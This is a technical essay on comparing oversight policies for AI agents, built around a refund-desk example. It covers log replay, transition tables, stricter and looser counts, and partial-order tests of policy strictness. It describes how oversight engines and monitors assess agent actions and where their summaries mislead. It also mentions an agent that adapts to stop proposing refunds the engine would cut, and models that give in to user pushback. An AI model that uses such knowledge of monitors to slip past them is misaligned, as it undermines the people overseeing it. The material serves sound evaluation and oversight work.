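If one policy contains another, it can't have the smaller count. The reverse doesn't hold, as the two refund policies show. In whole dollars and with two types of customer, *A* permits 200 amounts for each type, or 400 requests, and *B* permits 500 amounts for one type:

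| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Permitted by *A* | 400 |
| Permitted by *B* | 500 |
| Permitted by *A* but not *B* | 200 |
| Permitted by *B* but not *A* | 300 |

*B* has the larger total but rejects every new customer. The totals also depend on how the shop describes its requests. If it splits "new customer" into "new account" and "guest", *A* permits 600 requests and *B* still permits 500, so the order of the totals reverses even though neither policy has changed.

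Eiers and colleagues suggest that for incomparable policies the counts can show which is "objectively more permissive". That is true only if "more permissive" means having the larger total, because the count treats a $1 refund the same as a $500 one. Quacky's actual output for such a pair is more careful, since it states that neither policy contains the other and gives both difference counts, here 200 and 300.

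### Replaying a log

Many oversight policies can't be turned into the formulas a solver needs. For example, a check may send the customer's message to a language model and escalate the refund if the model's fraud score is above 0.7. No solver can work out which messages will score above 0.7, but the shop can run the check on messages it has already received.

Nomotic's *Counterfactual Behavioral Replay* describes a tool that pairs each logged intervention with the one that another configuration would have produced. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a live version of this comparison. The engine evaluates a trial policy on every real request but enforces only the active policies, and it counts the requests on which the trial policy would have changed the decision.

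The AWS tool tests each trial policy separately against the active ones. Suppose one trial policy would permit a refund that the engine now denies by default, and another would forbid it. The tool counts a change for the first policy, but if the shop activates both, the refund stays denied. A team that plans to introduce several policies together should therefore test them together.

A *transition table* counts how many cases moved from each old intervention to each new one. To build one, the shop has to:

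1. Choose a period and collect every action the agent proposed in it, including those the engine blocked.
2. Restore the facts that the engine consulted for each action, such as earlier refunds on the order.
3. Run the new policy on each action and record its intervention.
4. Count each pair, with the old intervention as the row and the new one as the column.

Suppose the shop replays 1,000 refund requests under the old and new policies from the solver example:

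| Old intervention | New: allow | New: modify | New: escalate | New: block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 640 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 700 |
| Modify | 0 | 170 | 90 | 0 | 260 |
| Escalate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 640 | 170 | 150 | 40 | 1,000 |

The 60 refunds that moved from allow to escalate are tightenings, and the 90 that moved from modify to escalate can't be ranked. The column totals also show that reviewers would have had 150 refunds to examine, up from none. The shop should still check that the 170 refunds in the modify-to-modify cell kept the same cap.

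If a check uses a language model, some differences may be due to chance. The shop can measure how many by replaying the *old* policy as well. If the replayed decisions differ from the logged ones on 20 of the 1,000 requests, then 20 differences under the new policy are weak evidence that the two policies differ.

### What a log can and cannot establish

A replay can prove that a new policy is not at least as strict as the old one, since a single loosened case is enough. A zero in the table doesn't prove that the new policy is at least as strict, because the replay may have missed such a case. If none of 1,000 representative requests moved from block to allow, the true share is probably below about 0.3%, which could still be 3,000 requests in a million. A fraudster looking for a gap will also send requests that are not representative. When a solver finds no loosened case, the result covers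 every possible request rather than a sample.

The log must also contain enough to reconstruct each decision. *Reckon*, a small open-source project, tested whether this was true of several systems. In OPA, a widely used policy engine, two decisions had the same input, policy version and engine version but opposite results, and nothing in the log explained the difference. In another system, the 12,286 bytes of saved data did not include the threshold that had separated two outcomes.

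*Reckon* also says that a team needs more evidence to test a looser policy than a tighter one. To find out what a tighter policy would have stopped, the team needs the condition each rule tested, the value it tested and the limit in force. To find out what a looser policy would have let through, it also needs the rejected actions and their values. If the shop's log contains only the refunds it paid, a replay can find refunds that a new policy would have treated more strictly, but none that it would have moved from block to allow.

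Even a complete log of proposals reflects the old policy. An agent that has learned that the engine cuts large refunds may have stopped proposing them, so the replay will contain few of the proposals it would make under a more generous policy.

### After the first changed decision

The most serious limit appears when an agent takes several steps to complete a task. If the new policy would have blocked the second step, the logged third step might never have happened, because the agent took it after the second step succeeded.

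*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly the two histories separate. The researchers took a web-browsing agent's chosen action off its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run in only 28% of cases, and the text of the pages reached in the two runs was only about half the same. Deleting an option differs slightly from blocking an action and explaining why, so the figure for an oversight policy could be higher or lower.

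The engine's own memory can change too, as with the trust score in Nomotic, which rises by 0.015 for an allowed and completed action and falls by 0.05 for a denial. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.44 when it proposes two refunds, and the new policy denies the first one, which the old policy allowed:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| First refund | Allow | Deny |
| Trust score afterwards | 0.455 | 0.39 |
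| Second refund, $800, an unclear case that scores badly on an important check | Modify | Escalate |

The second result changes because trust is now below the 0.4 threshold, which Nomotic's standard procedure applies before the important checks. "Modify" here both reduces the refund and requires confirmation, so with a $200 cap it scores (0, 200), while escalating the full refund scores (0, 800), which is looser. Tightening the first decision therefore loosens the second, although nobody changed the rules for unclear cases. A replay will catch this only if it recalculates the trust score instead of taking it from the log, and even then it will assume that the agent proposes the same second refund.

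*Reckon* treats everything after the first changed decision in a task as inference, not replay. The shop can follow this by building its transition table from only the first change in each task and listing later changes separately. For a desk where most tasks contain one refund, this will hardly alter the table. For a coding agent that runs fifty commands in a session, most of a table that includes later changes may come from steps that would not have occurred.

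The shop can learn what happens next only by letting the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to do this in a simulated environment. The program repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and confirms that every result matches the original exactly. It then substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue until it finishes or runs out of steps. Because the agent can also take a different path by chance, the program also runs a placebo, repeating the original action at that step and letting the agent continue. The effect of the substitution is the difference between the two sets of outcomes.

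The shop could use the same procedure to test an intervention by replacing a paid refund with a message saying that a manager must approve it. The method needs an environment that behaves identically every time, such as a simulated order database. Customers who receive $200 instead of $800 may complain, accept the amount or ask again, but the simulation will contain only the reactions its designers put in.

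## What counts of stricter and looser changes leave out

A transition table for four interventions has twelve cells for changes. Many replay tools reduce these to two counts, changes that made oversight stricter and changes that made it looser, and some then subtract one from the other. The summary is quick to read, but policies with very different effects can have the same summary.

### What replay tools report

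The documentation for Nomotic's replay tool includes a sample report on an agent that processes claims. The operator wants to know what would have happened if the engine had required a confidence score of 0.9 before allowing an action. Of 847 replayed actions, 23 would have had a different result, 18 of them stricter and 5 looser. The report gives the "net effect" as 2.1% of actions newly blocked.

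That percentage is 18 divided by 847. Subtracting the 5 looser changes would leave 13, or 1.5%. The percentage is also correct only if all 18 stricter changes were moves from allow to block, which is unlikely under Nomotic's own rules. By default, the engine allows an action that scores at least 0.70, denies one that scores 0.30 or less, and passes everything in between to a further stage. Requiring 0.9 sends actions that score between 0.70 and 0.9 to that stage, and neither of its built-in procedures denies an action with a score that high. They allow or escalate it, and one can also modify it. The 18 stricter changes may therefore include no blocks. The 5 looser changes are odd too, since requiring a higher score shouldn't loosen anything by itself. The figures are only an illustration, but a compliance officer who received such a report would believe that the new setting stops 18 more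 claims.

The tool sorts its results into stricter, looser, *lateral* and same. Nomotic defines a lateral change as a different verdict at the same level of strictness, such as a change from escalate to modify. Because Nomotic's MODIFY covers several effects, that example is accurate only when the modification requires confirmation and changes nothing else. A modification that cuts the refund to $200 is incomparable with escalate rather than equally strict.

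The report has fields for the total number of changes and for stricter and looser changes, but not for lateral ones. Subtraction gives the number of lateral changes, which is zero in the sample. For the shop's replay of 1,000 refunds, the same report would show 150 changes, with 60 stricter and 0 looser. The other 90 are lateral changes, in which a refund moved from a $200 cap to a reviewer who is allowed to pay $800. A reader can find them in the report's list of changed actions, but someone who reads only the stricter and looser counts will think the new policy only tightened 60 decisions.

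The example in *Simulation and Dry-Run*, a guide to ai-tool-guard, a library that checks agents' tool calls, uses even less information. It runs one log through two policies and counts the denials under each. It prints "stricter" if the new policy denies more calls and "more permissive" otherwise, even when the two policies are identical.

Suppose the shop's old policy allows 960 refunds and blocks 40. The new policy blocks the same 40 but sends 100 of the others to a reviewer. The program would label the new policy "more permissive", although every change makes it stricter. ai-tool-guard counts the calls that need approval, but the example comparison doesn't use that number. The tool's list of "blocked" calls includes those awaiting approval, so the new policy would have 40 denials and 140 blocked calls. The simulation also leaves out rate limits and injection detectors, so changing either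 would not affect the counts.

In a sample from Aegis' *Policy as Code for AI Agents*, the proposed policy blocks 12 actions that used to run, requires approval for 8 more, and leaves 227 unchanged, out of 247 replayed. The tool labels the new blocks "breaking" and the new approval requirements "stricter". This distinction is useful because the blocked actions will fail, while the other 8 will add to a reviewer's queue.

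Aegis also offers an automatic check that teams can run before a policy goes live. The check fails if the policy would newly block any action, so a policy that let every formerly blocked action run would pass. This suits a team worried about breaking its workflows, but a team worried about unsafe actions needs a check that fails if any action would be newly allowed.

### What kind of change occurred

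Suppose the shop is considering two policy changes, A and B, and replays the same 1,000 requests for $800 refunds under each. As before, "modify" means cutting the refund to $200.

| Move | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Allow to escalate | 30 | 0 |
| Allow to block | 0 | 30 |
| Block to escalate | 10 | 0 |
| Block to allow | 0 | 10 |
| Modify to escalate | 0 | 60 |
| Summary | 30 stricter, 10 looser | 30 stricter, 10 looser |

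The summary leaves out the 60 moves from modify to escalate, as Nomotic's two counts would. The effects of the two changes are quite different:

| Effect | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly blocked refunds that now run unattended | 0 | 10 |
| Formerly allowed refunds that the engine now refuses | 0 | 30 |
| Refunds added to the reviewers' queue | 40 | 60 |
| Change in the most the shop could pay unattended | −$24,000 | −$28,000 |
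| Change in the most the shop could pay overall | +$8,000 | +$20,000 |

Only B lets formerly blocked refunds run unattended. If the old policy blocked those ten because the accounts looked fraudulent, B has opened a gap that a fraudster can use repeatedly. Under A, a reviewer still has to approve each of the ten. Adding up the dollars doesn't reveal the problem either, because B reduces the unattended total by more than A does. Its other tightenings outweigh the ten refunds in the sum without making those ten any safer.

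*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, proposes a "decision diff" that lists the newly allowed, newly reviewed and newly denied cases before a policy goes live. The diff distinguishes A from B because A has only 40 newly reviewed cases, while B has 10 newly allowed, 60 newly reviewed and 30 newly denied. But the diff groups cases only by their new intervention. A's 40 newly reviewed refunds include 30 that used to run and 10 that the engine used to block. A reviewer should probably be more suspicious of those 10.

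Counting stricter and looser changes doesn't show whether anyone intended them. In Microsoft's *Policy Versioning*, a team decides to ban its agent from sending email, which previously required a person's approval. While editing the policy, someone accidentally bans money transfers too, which had also required approval. Of five tools tested under both versions, two move from escalate to deny. Transfers that a person used to approve now fail, yet the count of 2 stricter and 0 looser looks safe. The tutorial finds the mistake by comparing the changes with a list of the ones the team had planned.

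Merging different kinds of change can even reverse the result of a comparison. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines what language models do when a user disputes a correct answer. A model may switch to a wrong answer, or it may abandon its answer without committing to another. For one small model, the paper compares emotional objections with simple ones. Counting only switches to a wrong answer gave an odds ratio of 0.41, and including abandoned answers gave 1.47. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the two results point in opposite directions, though the merged result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079). For two larger models, the direction was the same either way, so merging does not always mislead, but a reader who has only the merged figure can't tell whether it has.

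### How the ranking affects the total

Now suppose a replay finds 50 refunds that moved from modify to escalate, 20 from allow to block, and 10 from block to allow. The net change depends on how the tool treats the 50:

| How the tool ranks the middle interventions | Stricter | Looser | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate above modify | 70 | 10 | +60 |
| Both on the same level | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Modify above escalate | 20 | 60 | −40 |

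Three vendors could replay the same log and, with correct arithmetic, one could report a large tightening, another a small tightening and the third a loosening. The first and last rows use the two consistent full rankings. The middle row follows Nomotic's approach and is no more neutral than the others, because it assumes that replacing a $200 cap with a review makes no difference to strictness.

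Let *n* be the net change among moves that every consistent full ranking treats the same way, and let *k* be the number of moves from modify to escalate minus the number in the opposite direction. The net total is *n* + *k* under one ranking and *n* − *k* under the other. Here *n* is 10 and *k* is 50. When *k* is larger than *n* in absolute value, the choice of ranking determines whether the policy appears stricter or looser. In the shop's earlier replay, *n* was 60 and *k* was 90, so the same log gives +150 under one ranking and −30 under the other.

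A total can be the same under both rankings even when many interventions have changed. If 50 refunds move from modify to escalate and another 50 move from escalate to modify, *k* is zero. Both rankings then give 70 stricter and 60 looser changes, for a net of +10, even though 100 of the refunds changed in ways that nobody can rank without choosing a purpose.

Adding a purpose widens the range. If the shop also cares about who receives the customer's data, a consistent full ranking may put escalate below allow, because escalating a request means a reviewer has to read it. Under that ranking, Change A, which the shop summarised as "30 stricter, 10 looser", becomes "0 stricter, 40 looser".

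### How the spacing affects the total

Some teams try to improve on counting by scoring the interventions, so that a move from allow to block counts for more than a move from allow to modify. Even if everyone accepts a single ranking, the total then depends on the distances between the steps. Suppose three refunds move from allow to modify and one moves from block to allow:

| Scores for allow, modify, escalate, block | Three moves to modify | One move from block to allow | Total |
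|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 5 | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | +6 | −4 | +2 |

All three sets of scores put the interventions in the same order, but the new policy comes out as unchanged, looser or stricter.

Researchers who use questionnaires have argued about this for almost a century. When a survey asks people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, the numbers show only an order. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the labels could just as well be 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, so the average of such ratings has no clear meaning. Some researchers defend averages over many related questions, but according to Syiem and Velloso, most agree that answers to a single question should not be treated as evenly spaced. An intervention is more like the answer to a single question, since the engine gives each action one of four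 labels.

If the shop replayed a million refunds in the same proportions, the three sets of scores would still disagree. A longer log makes the average more precise, but the spacing between scores is still arbitrary. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards for language models, where averaging ordered scores as if they were evenly spaced can reverse the apparent effects.

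Economists have debated how often such reversals are possible. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that some order-preserving rescaling can almost always reverse a comparison of two groups' average happiness. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on the assumed shape of the happiness distribution. In response, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research* gives a simple test of whether relabelling the answers could reverse a given regression result. Relabelling cannot reverse some results, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

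A replay has an equally simple test. Draw a line between each pair of neighbouring steps, and count how many actions cross it in each direction:

| Line between | Crossings towards stricter | Crossings towards looser | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and modify | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Modify and escalate | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Escalate and block | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the gaps between the steps are *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, the total score is:

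2*g*₁ − *g*₂ − *g*₃

The gaps can be any positive numbers, so a large *g*₁ makes the total positive and a small one makes it negative. The sign is the same for all gaps only when no two lines have net crossings in opposite directions. If the three refunds had moved from allow to block instead, the net would be +2 on every line, and the total would be a tightening whatever the gaps. The test assumes one full ranking, so the shop would have to repeat it for the other consistent full ranking.

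The spacing between scores is meaningful when the scores measure a real quantity. The three moves to modify reduce the most the shop could pay unattended by $1,800, and the move from block to allow raises it by $800, for a net reduction of $1,000. These amounts can be added because a dollar is worth the same at every step, but the total describes only the money at risk. The refund that used to be blocked may still be the one that worries the fraud team.

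### Partial answers from language models

Counting only stricter and looser changes can miss much of how language models handle risky requests. A model can answer fully, refuse, or give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. A partial answer resembles the "modify" intervention because the user immediately gets a reduced version of what they asked for.

OpenAI used to train the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that also teaches the model to give general, non-operational guidance when a full answer would be unsafe. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's responses earn rewards, each response receives:

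*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is how helpful the response is and *s* is how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. A completely unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it is unhelpful. A refusal that is well explained and suggests alternatives can also score high on helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, the two versions of a model differed only in their safety training. The other compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in design, data and general ability. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, four times each. An automated grader marked every response safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness:

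| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No value, such as a bare refusal |
| 2 | Safety education or general advice, but no direct help with the task |
| 3 | A partial answer or a concrete alternative |
| 4 | A full answer |

In the controlled comparison, both versions were about equally safe on malicious prompts, so a count of safe and unsafe responses would have shown almost no difference. But the safe responses were more than a point more helpful on average with the new training. The new version was also safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the training method may not account for all of that gap.

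A count of unsafe responses also doesn't show how harmful they could be. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The helpfulness average has the spacing problem too. It counts a move from a bare refusal to general advice the same as a move from a partial answer to a full one, so politer and more informative refusals could account for much of the one-point gain. A separate test avoids this problem because human reviewers chose the more helpful of two responses. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they preferred the new version 53% of the time and the old one 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, but the reviewers came from outside the company and did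 not see its safety policy.

A two-way measure has to put partial answers in one category or the other, and benchmarks differ on which. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two measures of how models treat harmless requests. One counts a safe partial answer as a success, and the other counts a partial refusal as an error. If a model fully answers 70 of 100 harmless prompts, partly answers 20 and refuses 10, it succeeds on 90 by the first measure and fails on 30 by the second.

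Counting full answers, partial refusals and full refusals separately can reveal changes that a count of full answers alone would miss. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), one model gave nearly the same share of full answers to harmless prompts under two training methods, 48.8% and 49.6%. Full refusals fell from 41.2% to 38.0%, so partial refusals must have risen by between 2 and 4 points. This change is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

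The loss is smaller when few cases fall in the middle category. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that even the GPT-5 family, which had the highest rate of safe completions, produced them only 7.9% of the time on average. For most of those models, a comply-or-refuse measure would have missed little. The same is true for a shop whose engine rarely modifies or escalates anything.

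It is tempting to solve the problem by scoring a partial answer halfway between a full answer and a refusal, but later evidence counts against that. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 models on ambiguous requests and sorted the responses by the kind of help they gave:

| Kind of response | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 58.1% |
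| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52.1% |

General answers left out the practical steps but were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a general answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. The models chose how to respond and may have given general answers mainly to the riskier prompts, so the table doesn't prove that withholding detail makes a response more dangerous. It does show that two responses that both withhold something can carry very different risks. Two interventions logged as "modify" can also differ this way.

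### When two counts are enough

If a policy can only allow or block, every stricter change is a move from allow to block, and every looser change is a move from block to allow. Two counts then describe the direction of every change, since there are no interventions in between to rank or space. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks how answers change as developers revise a prompt, traces this comparison of paired outcomes to McNemar's 1947 work in statistics.

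McNemar's method uses only the cases that changed. Suppose a new policy blocks 30 refunds that the old policy allowed and allows 10 that the old policy blocked. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about twice in 1,000 replays. So the new policy will probably block more refunds than the old one if future requests resemble those in the log. The calculation treats the requests as independent, so the shop should count ten attempts at the same refund as one.

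Comparing counts also works only if the cases matter about equally. If the 30 newly blocked refunds were for $20 each and the 10 newly allowed ones were for $800 each, the policy would look stricter by count, even though the change would stop $600 in payments and release $8,000.

Reports should give the number of stricter changes and the number of looser ones, because the difference between them hides how much changed. A net tightening of 20 could come from 30 stricter changes and 10 looser ones, or from 510 and 490. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar pattern in two versions of a small language model, each asked 2,000 exam questions ten times. The newer version's overall accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points higher, but it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It did worse in law and better in the other three subjects, so a law firm that upgraded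 because of the overall score might have got a worse model for its purposes.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in a reviewer's workload. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) compares neural networks with smaller, pruned versions that have nearly the same accuracy. With a fixed confidence threshold for accepting cases or sending them for review, the pruned versions typically reversed about 7% to 10% of the original networks' decisions. If equal numbers of cases switch in each direction, reviewers see different cases but the same number of them, so a count of reviews would not reveal the change.

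With more than two interventions, the counts can still show that the new policy is at least as strict as the old one on every action in the log. They show this only if the replay finds no looser changes and no moves between incomparable interventions, and if actions with the same label under both policies also kept the same limits. The result doesn't depend on the spacing between interventions or on which consistent full ranking the tool uses.

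## Reporting and choosing between policies that cannot be ranked

A report that goes beyond two counts takes little extra work, because the replay has already produced most of the numbers.

### What to report

Take the replay in which 50 refunds moved from modify to escalate, 20 from allow to block and 10 from block to allow, and suppose the log contained 400 refunds. The report should begin with the full transition table:

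| Old intervention | New: allow | New: modify | New: escalate | New: block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 200 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 220 |
| Modify | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 110 |
| Escalate | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Block | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 210 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 400 |

Four counts come next: 20 stricter, 10 looser, 50 incomparable and 320 unchanged. They should add up to the number of replayed actions, so a reader can check that no category is missing. A refund counts as unchanged only if its limit also stayed the same.

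The report should then give separate rates for the effects that people care about, split by how serious the action is. Here the shop splits refunds by size, with 300 of up to $500 and 100 above that:

| Effect of the new policy | Up to $500 | Above $500 | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly paid with no person involved | 2 (0.7%) | 8 (8%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Newly sent to a reviewer | 35 (11.7%) | 15 (15%) | 50 (12.5%) |
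| Newly refused | 18 (6%) | 2 (2%) | 20 (5%) |

Overall, the new policy refuses twice as many refunds as it releases. Above $500, it releases four times as many as it refuses.

The last row is a proxy for the tasks that customers can no longer complete. To count those tasks directly, the shop has to let the agent finish its work, because a replay doesn't show what happens after a changed decision.

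These rates should each be reported because a system can block more unwanted actions simply by blocking more of everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports them separately for this reason. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. One group approved or denied every action, and another decided only the actions that a model passed to them. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

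| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People completed most of the required actions in all three groups. Writing rules led to fewer prompts than approving everything, but blocking was weaker. Combining these results into a single score would have required deciding how many prompts one blocked action is worth. The difference in blocking between these two groups remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons, although Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising.

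Adding rates together can make very different systems look alike. Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model*, compared two models that predict which hospital patients will need to return within 30 days. They measured how much better each model was than a Swiss standard at placing patients in the right risk group:

| Net share of patients placed better | LACE+ | Epic |
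|---|---|---|
| Patients who returned | +1.01% | +71.54% |
| Patients who did not return | +3.27% | −67.24% |

The usual summary adds the two rows, which gives about 0.04 for each model. But LACE+ barely differs from the standard, while the Epic model moves far more patients into higher risk groups, whether correctly or not. Readers often can't check how patients changed groups. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* found that only 31.4% of the studies it examined reported this completely.

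Splitting harm by seriousness matters for the same reason. Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10 in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every level, so auto mode wasn't preventing only trivial damage. But users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

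The report should also include the number of actions checked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions, but 10,000 in a million. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check with that false-alarm rate catches every dangerous action. The check is about 99% accurate, but ten of every eleven actions it flags are harmless.

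### When only the shares are known

Sometimes there is no log to replay, because a vendor publishes only how often its engine uses each intervention. Suppose the shares for two policies are:

| Policy | Allow | Modify | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| *B* | 65% | 5% | 22% | 8% |

To compare them, look at every set of interventions that contains, along with each intervention in it, all the stricter ones. Mathematicians call this an *upper set*. Policy *B* is at least as strict as *A* if its share is at least as large in every such set, and stricter if it is also larger in at least one. The diamond has four sets to check:

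| Set | *A* | *B* | Is *B*'s share at least as large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 5% | 8% | Yes |
| Block and modify | 20% | 13% | No |
| Block and escalate | 15% | 30% | Yes |
| All but allow | 30% | 35% | Yes |

*A* has a smaller share than *B* in three of the four sets but a larger share in "block and modify", so the policies are incomparable. Someone using the scale with escalate above modify would call *B* stricter, because any set on that scale that contains modify must also contain escalate, and so "block and modify" is never checked.

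The test differs from comparing the columns one at a time, a distinction *Finite-valuation approximable structures* (2026) also draws. A policy that blocked everything it used to escalate would be stricter than before, even though its share of escalations would fall to zero.

Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977), in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, study this order in a more general form. They place one distribution below another if its average is no higher under every increasing function. For interventions, an increasing function is any scoring that never gives a stricter intervention a lower score. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) proves that checking the upper sets gives the same answer as checking all these functions. A policy that passes on all four sets therefore has at least as high an average under every reasonable scoring, whatever the spacing between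 the steps. *A* and *B* don't pass, and two scorings are enough to reverse their order:

| Scores for allow, modify, escalate, block | Average for *A* | Average for *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| 0, 3, 1, 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

### Why matched cases tell more than shares

Kamae and colleagues also cite a result by the mathematician Volker Strassen, which shows that if *B* passes the test, *A*'s interventions can be paired with *B*'s so that *B*'s is at least as strict in every pair. But the two interventions in a pair may belong to different requests. Suppose *A* blocks five refunds to accounts flagged for fraud and allows five to regular customers, while *B* does the opposite. Both policies block half the refunds and allow half, so each passes the test against the other, even though *B* refunds the flagged accounts.

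A failed test is more informative, provided both policies judged the same requests. *B*'s share of "block and modify" is 7 points below *A*'s, so at least 7% of requests must have moved from block or modify under *A* to allow or escalate under *B*. Each of those moves is either a loosening or can't be ranked.

If the policies judged different requests, the gap may be due to the customers rather than the rules, or to chance. A gap of 7 points would be unremarkable with separate samples of 100 requests, but hard to explain by chance with 1,000 requests each. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops a significance test for such comparisons and applies it to language models scored on several metrics.

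Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows how much matching adds. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Those totals alone leave open how many commands only the testers stopped. It could have been none or as many as 116, the number that auto mode missed. Anthropic also published the matched results, from which the whole table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
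|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode was much stricter in total but less strict on six commands, which a security team would want to read before switching.

### Agreement across every consistent full ranking

Checking the four sets amounts to asking whether the conclusion holds under every consistent full ranking. On a single scale, the sets to check are the strictest step, the two strictest and the three strictest:

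| Full ranking, from mildest to strictest | Sets to check |
|---|---|
| Allow, modify, escalate, block | Block; block and escalate; all but allow |
| Allow, escalate, modify, block | Block; block and modify; all but allow |

Between them, the two rankings produce exactly the four sets of the diamond. Likewise, the consistent full rankings of any finite partial order together produce exactly its upper sets. The top part of such a ranking is always an upper set, because nothing stricter than one of its members can rank below it. And for any upper set, there is a consistent ranking that lists everything outside the set before everything inside it.

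Researchers who help people choose between options with several criteria call a preference *necessary* if it holds under every scoring that fits what the decision-maker has said, and *possible* if it holds under at least one. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses both terms. We can use them in the report to state an uncertain result honestly, by saying that *B* is possibly but not necessarily stricter than *A*.

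### How many rankings a comparison needs

The diamond has only two consistent full rankings, but a longer list of interventions can have thousands. A few of them are often enough to recover the whole partial order. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, define the *dimension* of a partial order as the smallest number of full rankings that together agree on exactly the comparisons in the partial order.

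The diamond has dimension two. One ranking is too few because it would settle modify against escalate, while the two together leave only that pair open. Each intervention can therefore be described by two numbers, its positions in the two rankings:

| Intervention | Position with escalate above modify | Position with modify above escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 1 |
| Modify | 2 | 3 |
| Escalate | 3 | 2 |
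| Block | 4 | 4 |

One intervention is stricter than another exactly when both its numbers are higher. Storing the two numbers in separate database columns preserves this ordering. A single severity column would require an order between modify and escalate that nobody has justified. The numbers are only positions, so averaging them still makes no sense.

Adding a purpose doesn't always add a dimension. When the shop also cares about who receives the customer's data, escalate can go anywhere below block, which gives three full rankings. Two are still enough to represent the order: "escalate, allow, modify, block" and "allow, modify, escalate, block". Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set* states that the dimension never exceeds the size of the largest group in which no two items can be compared, which is two here.

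Some systems need more than two rankings. Dushnik and Miller construct a partial order for every possible dimension, and their example for dimension three can be restated in terms of redaction. Suppose an engine can hide any one or two of a customer's name, address and order history. Hiding the name is looser than hiding the name and address, but incomparable with hiding the address and history. These six interventions need three rankings, so giving each intervention two numbers cannot represent all the comparisons between them.

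A report can show readers a small set of scorings that disagree wherever disagreement is possible. In an example with ten countries, *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) found that three scorings reproduced every necessary preference and every open pair.

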